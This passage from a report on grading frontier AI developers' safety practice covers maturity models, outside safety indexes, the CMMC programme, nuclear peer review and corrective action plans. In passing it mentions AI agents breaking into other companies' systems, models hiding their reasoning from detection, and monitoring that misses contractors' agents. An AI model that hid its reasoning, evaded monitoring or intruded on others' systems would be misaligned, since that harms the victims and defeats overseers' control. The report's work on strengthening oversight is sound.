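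Dotan and colleagues reject the CMM's idea of a single path upwards. They note that Microsoft's model places senior management's support at the last stage, whereas in a small company the founder is often the first to care. Organisations also differ in whether they write a policy before or after putting it into practice. One start-up told them it feared a poor grade for having no written policies, although its staff were already doing the work. A model that allows for different paths probably suits frontier developers, which have grown from small laboratories into large companies within a few years. Written rules still matter more as a company grows, since new staff cannot pick up every habit from the founders.

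*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's scheme, which has 24 dimensions covering the organisation's foundations, how teams approach the work, and particular practices. Each dimension has five levels, from Latent to Leading. Microsoft's page of the same name presents the model as a tool for strategic planning workshops, so the people using it will often be grading themselves.

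MITRE, which helped with early work on the CMM, also has an AI maturity model. Its guide is subtitled "A Path to Successful AI Adoption" (MITRE, 2023). Organisations use the model to assess their own progress on 20 dimensions, grouped under six headings that include data and "Ethical, Equitable, and Responsible Use". A frontier developer would presumably do well on adopting AI, but that would be a poor guide to whether it could contain a dangerous model.

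| Model | What it grades | Levels | Who gives the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One AI system | 4 per row, 4 overall | Outside assurer |
| Dotan and colleagues | An organisation or its separate systems | 5 | Any assessor, with written evidence |
| Microsoft | An organisation's responsible-AI practice | 5, Latent to Leading | Workshop participants |
| MITRE | An organisation's adoption of AI | 5, Initial to Optimized | The organisation itself |
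| *AgentStripes* | One release of an AI agent | 8, from 0 to 7 | A language model and fixed software rules |

All of these distinguish between an organisation and its systems. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), which surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries, measured the maturity of each separately.

The evidence behind the models is thin. Microsoft's researchers consulted about 90 specialists and practitioners, which is good evidence of what such people consider important, but not that two assessors would give the same company the same grade or that a company at the Leading level causes less harm. In *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), the researchers later described the work as an "initial step". Dotan and colleagues held consultations and dry runs with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including people who had worked on the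 NIST framework, but expect "vast variations" in how assessors use the current scoring guidelines.

### No established model for frontier developers

No maturity model designed for frontier developers appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Private ones may exist. An expert told Kim and colleagues that consultancies such as McKinsey had an assurance process similar to theirs, but the researchers could not find a public description of it.

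Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models. A maturity level rates how well a company manages the danger from its models, whereas these frameworks often sort models into risk tiers, which rate how dangerous a model could be. The frameworks also do not share a scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they differ in their tiers and thresholds, how often companies test their models, and what companies promise to do about a dangerous one. Some companies might only pause development, while others might delete the model's weights.

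*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closest to a common measure, scoring the frameworks against weighted criteria. One company received 10 per cent for its plans to develop assurance processes. The assessors found no specific commitment to research on these processes, but gave partial credit because the company admitted that its current safeguards were insufficient.

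Percentages like this let readers compare companies and spot missing promises, but they only grade documents. A company could raise its score by publishing a better plan and then fail to follow it, or do excellent work in private and score badly. A percentage also doesn't describe the next step, as a maturity level is largely meant to.

An assurer could build a usable model by combining separate grades for process and outcome from Kim and colleagues, the requirement for written evidence from Dotan and colleagues, and compulsory safety behaviours from *AgentStripes*. The rows would have to be new, including ones for the security of model weights, tests during training, the control of internal agents and the authority to stop a release. The lower levels should be fairly easy to write, because assurers already know what an ignored procedure looks like. The top levels would be much harder because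 there are few good examples to copy, which is also why Paulk and colleagues struggled with theirs.

### When the top level means "ahead of the industry"

A maturity model can get around the shortage of examples by defining its top level as whatever the best companies do. The name "Industry-Leading" suggests this, although most of Kim and colleagues' descriptions set fixed requirements. For instance, to reach that level for responding to harm, a company needs real-time alerts and a tested way of withdrawing the model, whatever its rivals do. If every company came to have both, the requirements would still be worth meeting, but "Industry-Leading" would no longer be an accurate name for the level.

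A relative definition has the advantage that the standard rises as the industry improves. When one developer finds a better way to monitor its agents, the others have to catch up to keep their grades. The assurer also doesn't have to decide how much safety is enough.

The standard can fall as well. If the leading developer cut its testing period from six weeks to two, a rival that had always taken three would become the leader without changing anything. Because there are so few frontier developers, one company's decision could shift the whole scale. An assurer would also need to know about competitors' internal practices, much of which is confidential information.

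The most serious problem is that the best company in a weak industry may still be inadequate. Dotan and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 2 per cent of large companies reported keeping a log of AI incidents in 2022. Any company with a log, however badly kept, would have been ahead of nearly all the others. Similarly, the developer that is best at detecting when a model hides its reasoning may still be unable to do so reliably.

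A grade based on a fixed definition means the same thing whatever competitors do, but the definition becomes outdated. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed thought the matrix reflected current best practice, but warned that it would need a plan for updates because AI development keeps changing. For example, a definition written in 2024 might have focused on testing before public release. By summer 2026, a developer could have fully met it and still had an internal model break into another company's systems.

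A third option is to define a level by the danger a developer at that level should withstand, for example "a well-funded criminal group could not steal the weights". This comes closest to what the public wants to know. It works best for security, where an assurer can hire skilled attackers to attempt the theft. It is much less practical where researchers cannot yet test the danger properly, and even in security the attackers keep improving.

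An assurer could combine these approaches by grading a developer's practice against fixed, dated descriptions and separately stating how it compares with that of other developers and whether it is adequate for the risk. An entry on weight security might read: "The developer meets Level 4 under the December 2026 definitions. Its security is stronger than that of the other developers we examined, but it is unlikely to stop a determined government from stealing the weights."

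## Using maturity levels to track progress, and what tests have shown

To track a developer's progress, an assurer first grades each area of practice as a baseline and agrees a target level for each. Later, the assurer grades the areas again against the same descriptions and records why each grade did or did not change.

The targets should depend on risk, since aiming for the top level everywhere would spend money where it does little good. The assurer can ask how much harm a failure would cause, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether another safeguard would catch the failure. On these grounds, protecting model weights deserves a high target. Someone other than the developer should have a say in setting the targets, because a company that sets its own may choose ones it has already met. The targets also need revisiting as models become more capable.

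### One developer, assessed three times

Suppose an assurer grades six areas at an invented developer once a year, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Area | Target | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Reason recorded in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Practice unchanged |
| Release decisions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Practice unchanged |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Assurer saw the full test logs for the first time |
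| Control of internal AI agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Monitoring still misses agents that contractors run |
| Handling of staff concerns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Staff began using a direct line to the board |
| Incident response | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Managers have still not approved a written procedure |
| Mean | | 2.33 | 2.83 | 3.17 | |

The company could truthfully announce that its average score had risen by 36 per cent in two years, even though its incident response had not improved. If an internal agent broke into another company's systems, staff would still have to work out who should stop it and who should tell the victim.

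The percentage is also meaningless, because maturity levels are ranks with no fixed distance between them. A rival at Level 3 in all six areas has a mean of 3.00, so it appears slightly worse than this developer in year 3. But if moving up from Level 1 matters most, the levels could be numbered 0, 5, 8 and 9 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order of the levels is the same, but this developer now averages 7.17 and the rival 8, so the ranks alone cannot show which company is better overall.

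An average can also hide a decline. If the security of the weights had fallen from Level 4 to Level 2 in year 3, the mean would have stayed at 2.83, even though the company's most valuable files had become much easier to steal.

Reporting only the lowest score, by contrast, hides progress. This developer would receive a 1 three years running, although it raised its grade in the other five areas. A fairer summary would count the targets it met: one of six in year 1, two in year 2 and four in year 3. That count uses the levels only as ranks, but it needs the lowest score beside it, with the risk in plain words: "Incident response: Level 1, target 3. Nobody is clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous agent."

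The column of reasons matters as much as the scores. The grade for dangerous-capability tests rose because the assurer saw more evidence. If the company was already testing this well in year 2, the grade should have been 4 then, and only one area actually improved in the final year. A new assurer, new criteria or a different range of systems under review can also change a score.

Kim and colleagues propose basing each recommendation on the description of the next maturity level. The assurer can start the following visit by checking whether the organisation has acted on each recommendation and, if not, finding out why and revising the advice.

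### The Carnegie Mellon tests

Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. Two members of the research team applied it in interviews of one to two hours.

One system was a private company's tool for tagging business documents with standard labels. The company had already withdrawn it when the researchers interviewed four employees, who worked in leadership, design, development and deployment. They learned that business leaders had pushed for the tool despite scant evidence that it was technically feasible, because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users and ended up, in the designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it badly in testing, and the company never put it into service.

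The other system, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed three people who had designed and built it, one leader and three users. One user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way of finding out.

Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and the leader interviewed about the tagging tool had joined after the initial case for it was made. One housing worker found it hard to answer questions about work done long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can carry out only one assessment, an early one may be the most valuable. Turnover is also a good reason to record why a score changed while the people responsible are still there.

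These findings are useful but a weak test of the matrix. The researchers used the interviews about the tagging tool to help write the matrix, applied it to the same tool, and then revised their interview questions. The housing system was the only new case on which they tested the revised version. The problems were also familiar, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and an experienced consultant might well have found them without a matrix. The researchers did not interview anyone in need of housing, and one worker doubted that such people would understand the questions.

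The researchers also interviewed six experts: three with experience at large financial companies, two lawyers at a large car manufacturer and the director of a nonprofit. They found the experts through their own contacts and further referrals. Each expert saw a presentation lasting about ten minutes, so their opinions on how easy the framework would be to use were predictions.

Most of the experts thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn. Two did not expect assessors to make many mistakes. Three expected errors from differences in skill and judgement, and one of them warned that these could be "quite severe" for a risky system. One expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level. Three said it needed changes for companies that build on someone else's model, such as a separate role for the people who integrate it. The nonprofit director's doubt about general-purpose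 AI is the most relevant to frontier developers, because neither trial involved a general-purpose system.

One of the lawyers could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, reasoning that internal teams know the business and its systems better. In October 2026, Anthropic decided to admit a METR team, which shows that at least one frontier developer will accept close outside scrutiny. However, the team has not announced any plan to grade the company's maturity.

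Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on outcomes, examined work that had mostly already happened, and did not return to see whether either organisation improved. They say a proper test would randomly assign organisations to use the framework or not and follow them over several years. Some of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which could benefit if AI assurance became a standard service. The tests show that the interviews can uncover real problems, but they provide no evidence that a rising grade means a system is getting safer.

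### Whether higher levels predict better results

The best evidence on that question comes from ordinary software. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, followed one large software firm for 20 years as it built an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. The firm rose from Level 1 to Level 5 of the Capability Maturity Model over that period, although it fell from Level 3 to Level 2 in the thirteenth year and recovered a year later. Teams from outside the site carried out all the appraisals.

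The researchers analysed 7,545 defects, 6,190 of which the firm or its customer found before the customer accepted the software. They asked whether defects were less likely to be severe at higher levels, counting a defect as severe if it crashed the program or stopped an important function from working. These are their estimates for defects found before acceptance:

| Type of project | Severe share at Level 1 | Severe share at Level 5 |
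|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

Higher maturity was associated with a much smaller share of severe defects on big or complicated projects, but with almost no difference on simple ones. The difference before acceptance was also small when the customer's requirements were vague. On an average project, each extra maturity level was associated with a drop in the share of severe defects of about 3 percentage points before acceptance and about 14 points once the software was in use.

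This design is stronger than a comparison of different companies because the firm, the customer, the system and the programming language stayed the same. Both the firm and the customer also checked how severe each defect was. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect from team experience or turnover. But the firm's level mostly rose with time, so other gradual improvements could explain part of the result. The temporary fall to Level 2 helps separate maturity from time, though it is only one episode. The study also measured the share of defects that were severe, which would fall if better reviews uncovered many more trivial defects, even if the number of severe defects did not fall.

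Hewlett-Packard's own quality programme had less encouraging results. Harter and colleagues report that over nine years the company cut its defect density by a factor of six, but critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5. It had aimed for a factor of ten on both.

Other studies mostly favour higher maturity. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from a major IT company and found that more mature processes took more work but led to better products, and that the time saved through better quality outweighed the extra effort. This may not be independent confirmation, however. A related paper by Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records from an IT company's systems integration division, and the 20-year study also took place in such a division, so all three may describe the same firm.

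At Motorola, a software unit that rose from Level 2 to Level 5 cut its defects from 890 to about 126 per million lines of code, adjusted for programming language. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) cites this result and a Software Engineering Institute report that credits the newer CMMI with a 60 per cent reduction in work at Boeing Australia. The Institute developed the model, and such reports are more likely to include striking successes than disappointments. The paper also cites a study that found no significant link between process improvement and development costs.

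Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations, all at Level 5. Software size was the only factor that significantly predicted effort, delivery time and defects. Their models' predictions were off by an average of about 12 per cent for effort and time, and about 49 per cent for defects. They infer that mature processes make results more predictable by reducing the influence of other factors. That may be right, but the study had no projects at lower levels for comparison. The four organisations were also a convenience sample from the 141 at Level 5 worldwide, and well-run companies may be more likely both to seek a high rating and to deliver on time.

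Maturity probably helped these companies write better software, though how much is uncertain. Customers could say fairly exactly what an inventory system should do, but nobody can yet fully specify how a highly capable AI model should behave. In this respect, frontier AI resembles the vaguely specified projects, on which maturity did least to reduce severe defects before acceptance. The benefit may be greater for work that a developer can specify, such as deciding who may copy the model weights.

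Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI maturity levels. Researchers could do one without waiting for disasters by counting smaller, more frequent failures, such as missed approvals, overdue repairs and agents running without monitoring, and checking whether these become rarer as maturity levels rise.

### What outsiders can grade

Outside raters have graded AI companies several times without inside access. The best-known series is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts used fixed standards to give each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The Institute averaged these grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

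| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Summer score | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

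The "existential safety" domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic's D+ in this domain is easy to miss because its overall grade is a C+, an average that includes a B+ for sharing information. Openness is valuable, but it does not make up for a company's lack of a credible plan to control its models.

Some of the changes between editions are too small to interpret. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the full report describes it as a C+ in one place. If five experts had graded each domain, raising two or three of their grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at its previous level. xAI's fall from D to F, two places on the grading scale, is harder to dismiss. But for the first time, xAI also did not answer the Institute's survey, so the experts had less evidence about it.

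Outsiders can grade published documents well and compare successive versions. The experts noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the main news from the report. Outsiders can also run public safety tests on released models, read court cases, and check whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, which only Anthropic and OpenAI did.

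Outside graders cannot see much of what an assurer most needs to grade. The Future of Life Institute did not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. It had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Safety culture is also difficult to judge from outside. The Institute sent nine companies 35 questions to fill some of the gaps, but only five replied.

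OpenAI's answers show that such a survey can add new information. It was the only company to explain how its external tests related to its internal use of models, and it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts reasonably criticised this timing, but other companies may have done the same, or worse, without disclosing it.

A few indicators concern a company's opinions more than its practice, such as whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and whether it answered the Institute's survey. A company could run its safety work well and do badly on both.

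The grades also reflect only evidence the Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before METR's team arrived at Anthropic. The experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, though this may now be less true of Anthropic. The index is useful to customers comparing what companies have promised and disclosed, but an assurer with inside access should use it mainly as a list of claims to check.

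### When assessors disagree

If two assurers grading the same evidence often differ by one level, a rise of one level may mean only that a different person did the grading. The simplest remedy is to have two people grade the same evidence separately before discussing it, and to publish how often they agreed.

Raw agreement can be flattering. Suppose that two assurers grade the 82 rows of the Carnegie Mellon matrix and agree on 60 of them, or 73 per cent. If each gave half the rows a 2 and the other half a 3, they would have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

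(0.73 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.46

The assurers have achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so a one-level change in a single row would be weak evidence of progress. They could use their disagreements to find and rewrite vague descriptions.

The software firm in the 20-year study used a version of this check. The firm and its customer separately rated how complex each project was and how clear its requirements were, then met to settle any differences before work began. Similarly, a new assurer could regrade the previous year's evidence before looking at the new evidence. Any difference from the original grades would come from the assurer, since the company's practice that year cannot have changed.

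The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential and lets them decide how to weight each indicator. Confidentiality may help the experts speak freely, but readers can't tell whether a C was unanimous or the average of an A and several Ds. The Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain without naming the experts.

### Writing documents to earn a level

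Writing a policy is much quicker than changing what people do, and Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may use assurance for "performative compliance". They suggest that researchers study whether regularly publishing assurance reports would put useful reputational pressure on companies. Publication alone could also reward companies for better-looking documents, so the assurer has to check that people use those documents.

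The Future of Life Institute assesses whistleblowing with separate indicators for whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened to people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but expert reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found mismatches between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

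A company without a track record is harder to grade. Some of the experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Employees may have had no complaints or been afraid to make them. An assurer with access to staff could interview a random sample in private, or submit a harmless test complaint with the board's approval and see how the company handles it.

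The assurer should give the invented developer in the table Level 3 only after staff have used the newly approved incident procedure in real incidents or unannounced drills.

### Changing the criteria

Criteria have to change as AI does, but changing them can make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The latest AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Both went into the "current harms" domain, where xAI received an F partly because its chatbot had reportedly produced sexual images of children. The experts graded the domain as a whole, so no one can recalculate xAI's grade without the new indicators or tell how much of any difference from its previous grade comes from them.

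When criteria change, the assurer can grade the company once against both the old and new versions. Suppose the new description of Level 3 for controlling internal agents requires the developer to monitor contractors' agents too. The developer in the example would then score 3 under the old criteria and 2 under the new ones, and the report should show both. The next assessment can use the new criteria alone, with 2 as the baseline. Without double grading, the company would seem to have got worse when only the standard had risen, and managers might resist future improvements to the criteria.

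## Getting weak areas fixed: from a finding to a verified remedy

An assurer can measure a weakness repeatedly without obliging anyone to fix it. In the last section's example, the invented developer scored Level 1 for incident response three years in a row, and its managers still did not approve a written procedure.

Two of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed, both lawyers at a large car manufacturer, wanted an ongoing partnership for this reason. The assurer would define how it would help the organisation reach higher levels, and the organisation would commit to improving wherever its level was low. A third expert, the director of a nonprofit, thought that assessing a system against goals the organisation had set would motivate the organisation to improve. Neither of the study's trials tested this advice.

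The advice fills a gap in the framework. The assurer bases its recommendations on the next maturity level and follows them up at the next visit, but the organisation hasn't committed to acting on them, so it can ignore them without penalty.

The best time to get a developer to promise to fix weak areas is before the first assessment, when it doesn't yet know which findings will be awkward. The contract could require the developer to answer every finding within 30 days, name someone responsible for each repair, pay for a recheck and tell its board about missed deadlines. The assurer could promise to explain the criteria and comment on proposed repairs, but it should probably not design repairs that it will later have to judge.

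A maturity model's next-level criteria suit gradual improvement. They are less useful after a specific breach, because a description of good practice doesn't explain why people departed from it. After a breach, a developer needs a corrective action plan, which is a written commitment to fix a finding that names an owner, a deadline and the evidence required to close the finding.

### One finding, step by step

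Suppose a developer's policy forbids releasing a model to outside users before a safety committee has finished reviewing it. On 9 March the developer gives a new model to 40 business customers. The committee finishes its review on 15 March and finds nothing alarming. In May, an assurer compares the release dates with the committee's minutes and notices the six-day gap. It then checks the past year's other releases and finds that the developer released 3 of 12 models too early.

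The assurer first has to decide how serious the finding is. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that certify management systems, a failure to meet a requirement is a "major nonconformity" if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a "minor" one if it does not. Several minor failures to meet the same requirement can add up to a major one.

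A nonconformity's grade determines what the certifier must check. Before issuing a first certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has dealt with every major nonconformity. If it cannot verify this within six months of the main audit, it must repeat that audit. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the organisation's plan and can wait until the next surveillance audit, perhaps a year later, to check the result.

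The early releases are a major finding on this scale, because the policy exists to stop a model reaching the public before anyone knows whether it is safe. The breach is still major even though the committee reached a favourable conclusion in March, because the company released the model before it knew the outcome.

The developer then gets a draft and replies that one of the three releases only corrected a billing error and left the model unchanged, so the policy did not apply. The change log confirms this, and the assurer reduces the count to 2 of 11. The developer also argues that the March gap was harmless. The assurer keeps the grade but prints the objection. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which companies can correct errors and supply missing evidence at set points, and the final record includes their responses where appropriate. They suggest arbitration for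 disputes that remain, provided it doesn't hold up the rest of the audit.

The next step is to find the cause. The developer first explains that a launch manager misread the calendar, which would suggest training launch managers. The assurer asks why the release software let the mistake through, and learns that anyone on the launch team can tick a box marked "review complete". The launch had also moved forward by a week without anyone telling the committee. Given these two problems, a better-trained manager might still have made the same mistake.

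In management standards, a "correction" repairs the failure itself and a "corrective action" removes its cause. The developer needs both. The committee never finished reviewing the other model that was released early, in November, so customers have been using an unreviewed model for half a year. Changing the software would prevent the next early release, but the November model would still be unreviewed.

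| Part of the plan | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Correction | The committee finishes the November review by 12 June, and the company withdraws the model if it fails |
| Corrective action | The release software accepts only an approval that the committee has signed, and alerts the committee when a launch date moves |
| Owner | The head of engineering |
| Deadline | 31 August |
| Interim safeguard | Two executives, one from outside the launch team, read the committee's minutes before each release |
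| Closing evidence | The software blocks a harmless test model that lacks approval, and the records show no early releases since June |
| Independent check | The assurer attempts the test release and inspects the original records |
| Escalation | The chief executive hears of a missed deadline after one week, and the board after 30 days |

The head of engineering is a better owner for the remedy than the chair of the safety committee, who cannot change the release software. The head of engineering can change it and controls the budget for it.

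Release records alone would take a long time to show that the repair worked. If the company still released 2 models in 11 too early, it would have a 37 per cent chance of releasing none of its next five too early. The assurer would have to see 15 correctly timed releases in a row before that chance fell below 5 per cent, which would take well over a year at the company's current pace. The assurer can check the repair in an afternoon by trying to release a test model without approval. It still needs some records, however, because the test would not reveal whether executives had started pressing the committee to sign sooner.

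### Accepting a risk and ignoring one

A developer may have a good reason to leave a weakness in place. The company in the example might want an emergency route for security fixes that cannot wait for the committee. To accept that risk properly, it would write down what could go wrong, what limits the harm, which executive accepts the risk and when the acceptance expires. It might allow emergency fixes only for models already on the market and require a full review within 48 hours. If the weakness has just sat in a spreadsheet since its deadline passed, the assurer will find no signature or expiry date.

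When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, in August 2025, it said publicly which outside advice it had taken and which it had declined. Outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, had reviewed its method for estimating how much harm someone could do by retraining the models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI said that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It also described the other three urgent recommendations and explained why it had declined them.

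Who bears the risk also matters. A chief executive can reasonably accept a risk to the company's own revenue, but a weakness in the tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons mainly endangers people who have no say in the decision. For risks like this, the assurer could insist on formal acceptance by the board and keep the finding open in its public report.

### The same finding with and without a return visit

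If the May review was a one-off audit, the auditor delivers its report in June, with the finding, the developer's reply and the plan, and then leaves. In September the developer announces that it has implemented the auditor's recommendations. A customer reading both documents could not tell whether it had done so or whether the engineers had run short of time and only added a message reminding launch managers to check with the committee.

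The cheapest improvement is to pay for one more visit. In September, the auditor would attempt the test release, click past the reminder and refuse to close the finding. The visit would take a few days and require no lasting relationship, so the need to verify repairs is only a modest argument for continuous assurance.

A standing assurer can also watch the interim safeguard during the summer, when the company is still relying on people to read the minutes. In July it might notice that one of the two executives had approved a release without opening the minutes. It can also catch a repair that later fails. Suppose the lock works in September, but in February the company moves to new release software that lacks it. A standing assurer that had made the lock a validity condition would reopen the finding, which the one-off auditor's file would still list as closed.

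The assurer might also see that three overdue repairs in different areas are waiting for the same small engineering team. The remedy would then be to hire more engineers, which is not in any of the three repair plans.

A standing assurer can, however, keep granting extensions. Each 60-day delay may seem reasonable to people who know how busy the engineers are, but three such delays make the repair six months late. The contract can limit this by stating who may extend a deadline and how often. The report should show the original deadline beside the current one.

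### A time limit with contracts at stake: CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US programme for companies that handle sensitive defence information, has unusually precise rules for open findings. Despite its name, it mostly checks whether a contractor meets a list of requirements. SecurityWeek reports that the programme originally had five levels and now has three.

Level 2 has 110 requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Under the rule in eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a contractor with unmet requirements can still get "conditional" status if it scores at least 80 per cent, or 88 points.

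Besides the score, qualifying depends on which requirements remain open. Each must be worth one point, with one exception for encryption that lacks federal validation. Some requirements can never stay open, including several on physical access and visitors. A contractor that fails 22 eligible one-point requirements can therefore qualify with a score of 88, while one that fails a single five-point requirement cannot, even though it scores 105. An assurer of frontier developers could copy this rule so that good paperwork could not make up for a serious gap in the security of model weights.

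Conditional status lasts 180 days, during which the contractor can still win contracts from the department, according to the Federal Register (2025). In that time the contractor must fix every open item and pass a "closeout" assessment, which covers only those items. At Level 2, an authorised outside assessor must carry out the closeout assessment if the contract requires outside certification. If the contractor misses the deadline, its status expires and it cannot win new contracts that require that status. A senior official must also affirm in writing that the contractor complies, after the closeout and every year.

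Several smaller rules would transfer easily to AI:

- A plan to meet a requirement never counts as meeting it, and assessors do not accept drafts as evidence.
- The contractor has 10 business days after the active assessment to produce evidence against a finding, unless the assessor has already delivered the final report.
- The contractor keeps its evidence for six years and gives the assessor a digital fingerprint of each file, so that investigators can detect later changes.

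The treatment of exceptions is less satisfactory. Assessors mark a requirement as met if the contractor's security plan describes a lasting exception to it and any measures that reduce the risk. They do the same for a temporary deficiency if the contractor is managing it properly and making progress. Both allowances are practical, since some old equipment cannot be fully secured. But someone who sees a score of 110 cannot tell how many exceptions it includes.

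The government has yet to apply these rules at full scale. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, suspended the programme's second phase, which would have required outside assessments for new Level 2 contracts from 10 November. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the change removes costly and time-consuming bureaucracy (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, according to SecurityWeek.

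Contractors still have to assess themselves, which includes checking their own repairs. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an obvious interest in that view, but record scores that contractors themselves doubt lend it some support.

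The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies also wanted the programme to rely less on point-in-time assessments. By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

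CMMC is therefore useful as a set of well-drafted rules, but it provides little evidence that such rules improve security. The cost to small firms matters much less for frontier developers, which are few and mostly rich, but the shortage of assessors would be at least as serious for them as it is for CMMC.

### Decades of repeat visits: nuclear peer review

Nuclear power has a much longer record of outsiders returning to the same sites. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, grade it from 1 to 5 and send a confidential report to the company's chief executive. The next team looks at what the company has done about earlier findings.

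The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a similar service to countries that request it. About 18 months after a review, a smaller team returns and rates each issue "resolved", "satisfactory progress" or "insufficient progress". The middle rating is useful for repairs that take years, although an assurer would need to stop issues from staying there indefinitely.

American reactors became more reliable after INPO began its visits. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which occur when a reactor's safety systems detect a problem, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Peer review probably contributed, but the federal regulator also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and companies lose a lot of money whenever a reactor stops. INPO visited every American plant, so there were no unreviewed ones to compare them with.

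At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's accurate findings achieved less than a regulator's order and pressure on the company's leaders. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered a shutdown after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the top of the company. The president resigned and the chairman retired early in 1988.

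Frontier developers could copy the return visits more easily than the peer inspections. American power companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could let one another's engineers inspect their plants without losing customers to them. They also knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies may share that concern, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and would be much more reluctant to show a rival their unreleased models.

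### Repairs that AI developers have reported

Some AI developers have changed their systems after outside testing. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of learning about them from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards instead of only patching a weakness that American and British government testers had found in them.

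OpenAI's speed suggests that a developer can make a correction almost immediately when outsiders report a clear technical problem. Anthropic's redesign is closer to a corrective action, because it dealt with a whole class of weakness. Both accounts come from the companies, and they would be stronger evidence if the testers had published the date of each finding, the repair and the result of a retest.

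The companies also had good reason to want these repairs, since neither obviously delayed a launch or reduced anyone's authority. The lock in the invented example would do both. A developer that quickly fixes technical flaws might still resist a finding about who may approve a release, so an assurer should track the two kinds of finding separately.

### What makes a commitment bind

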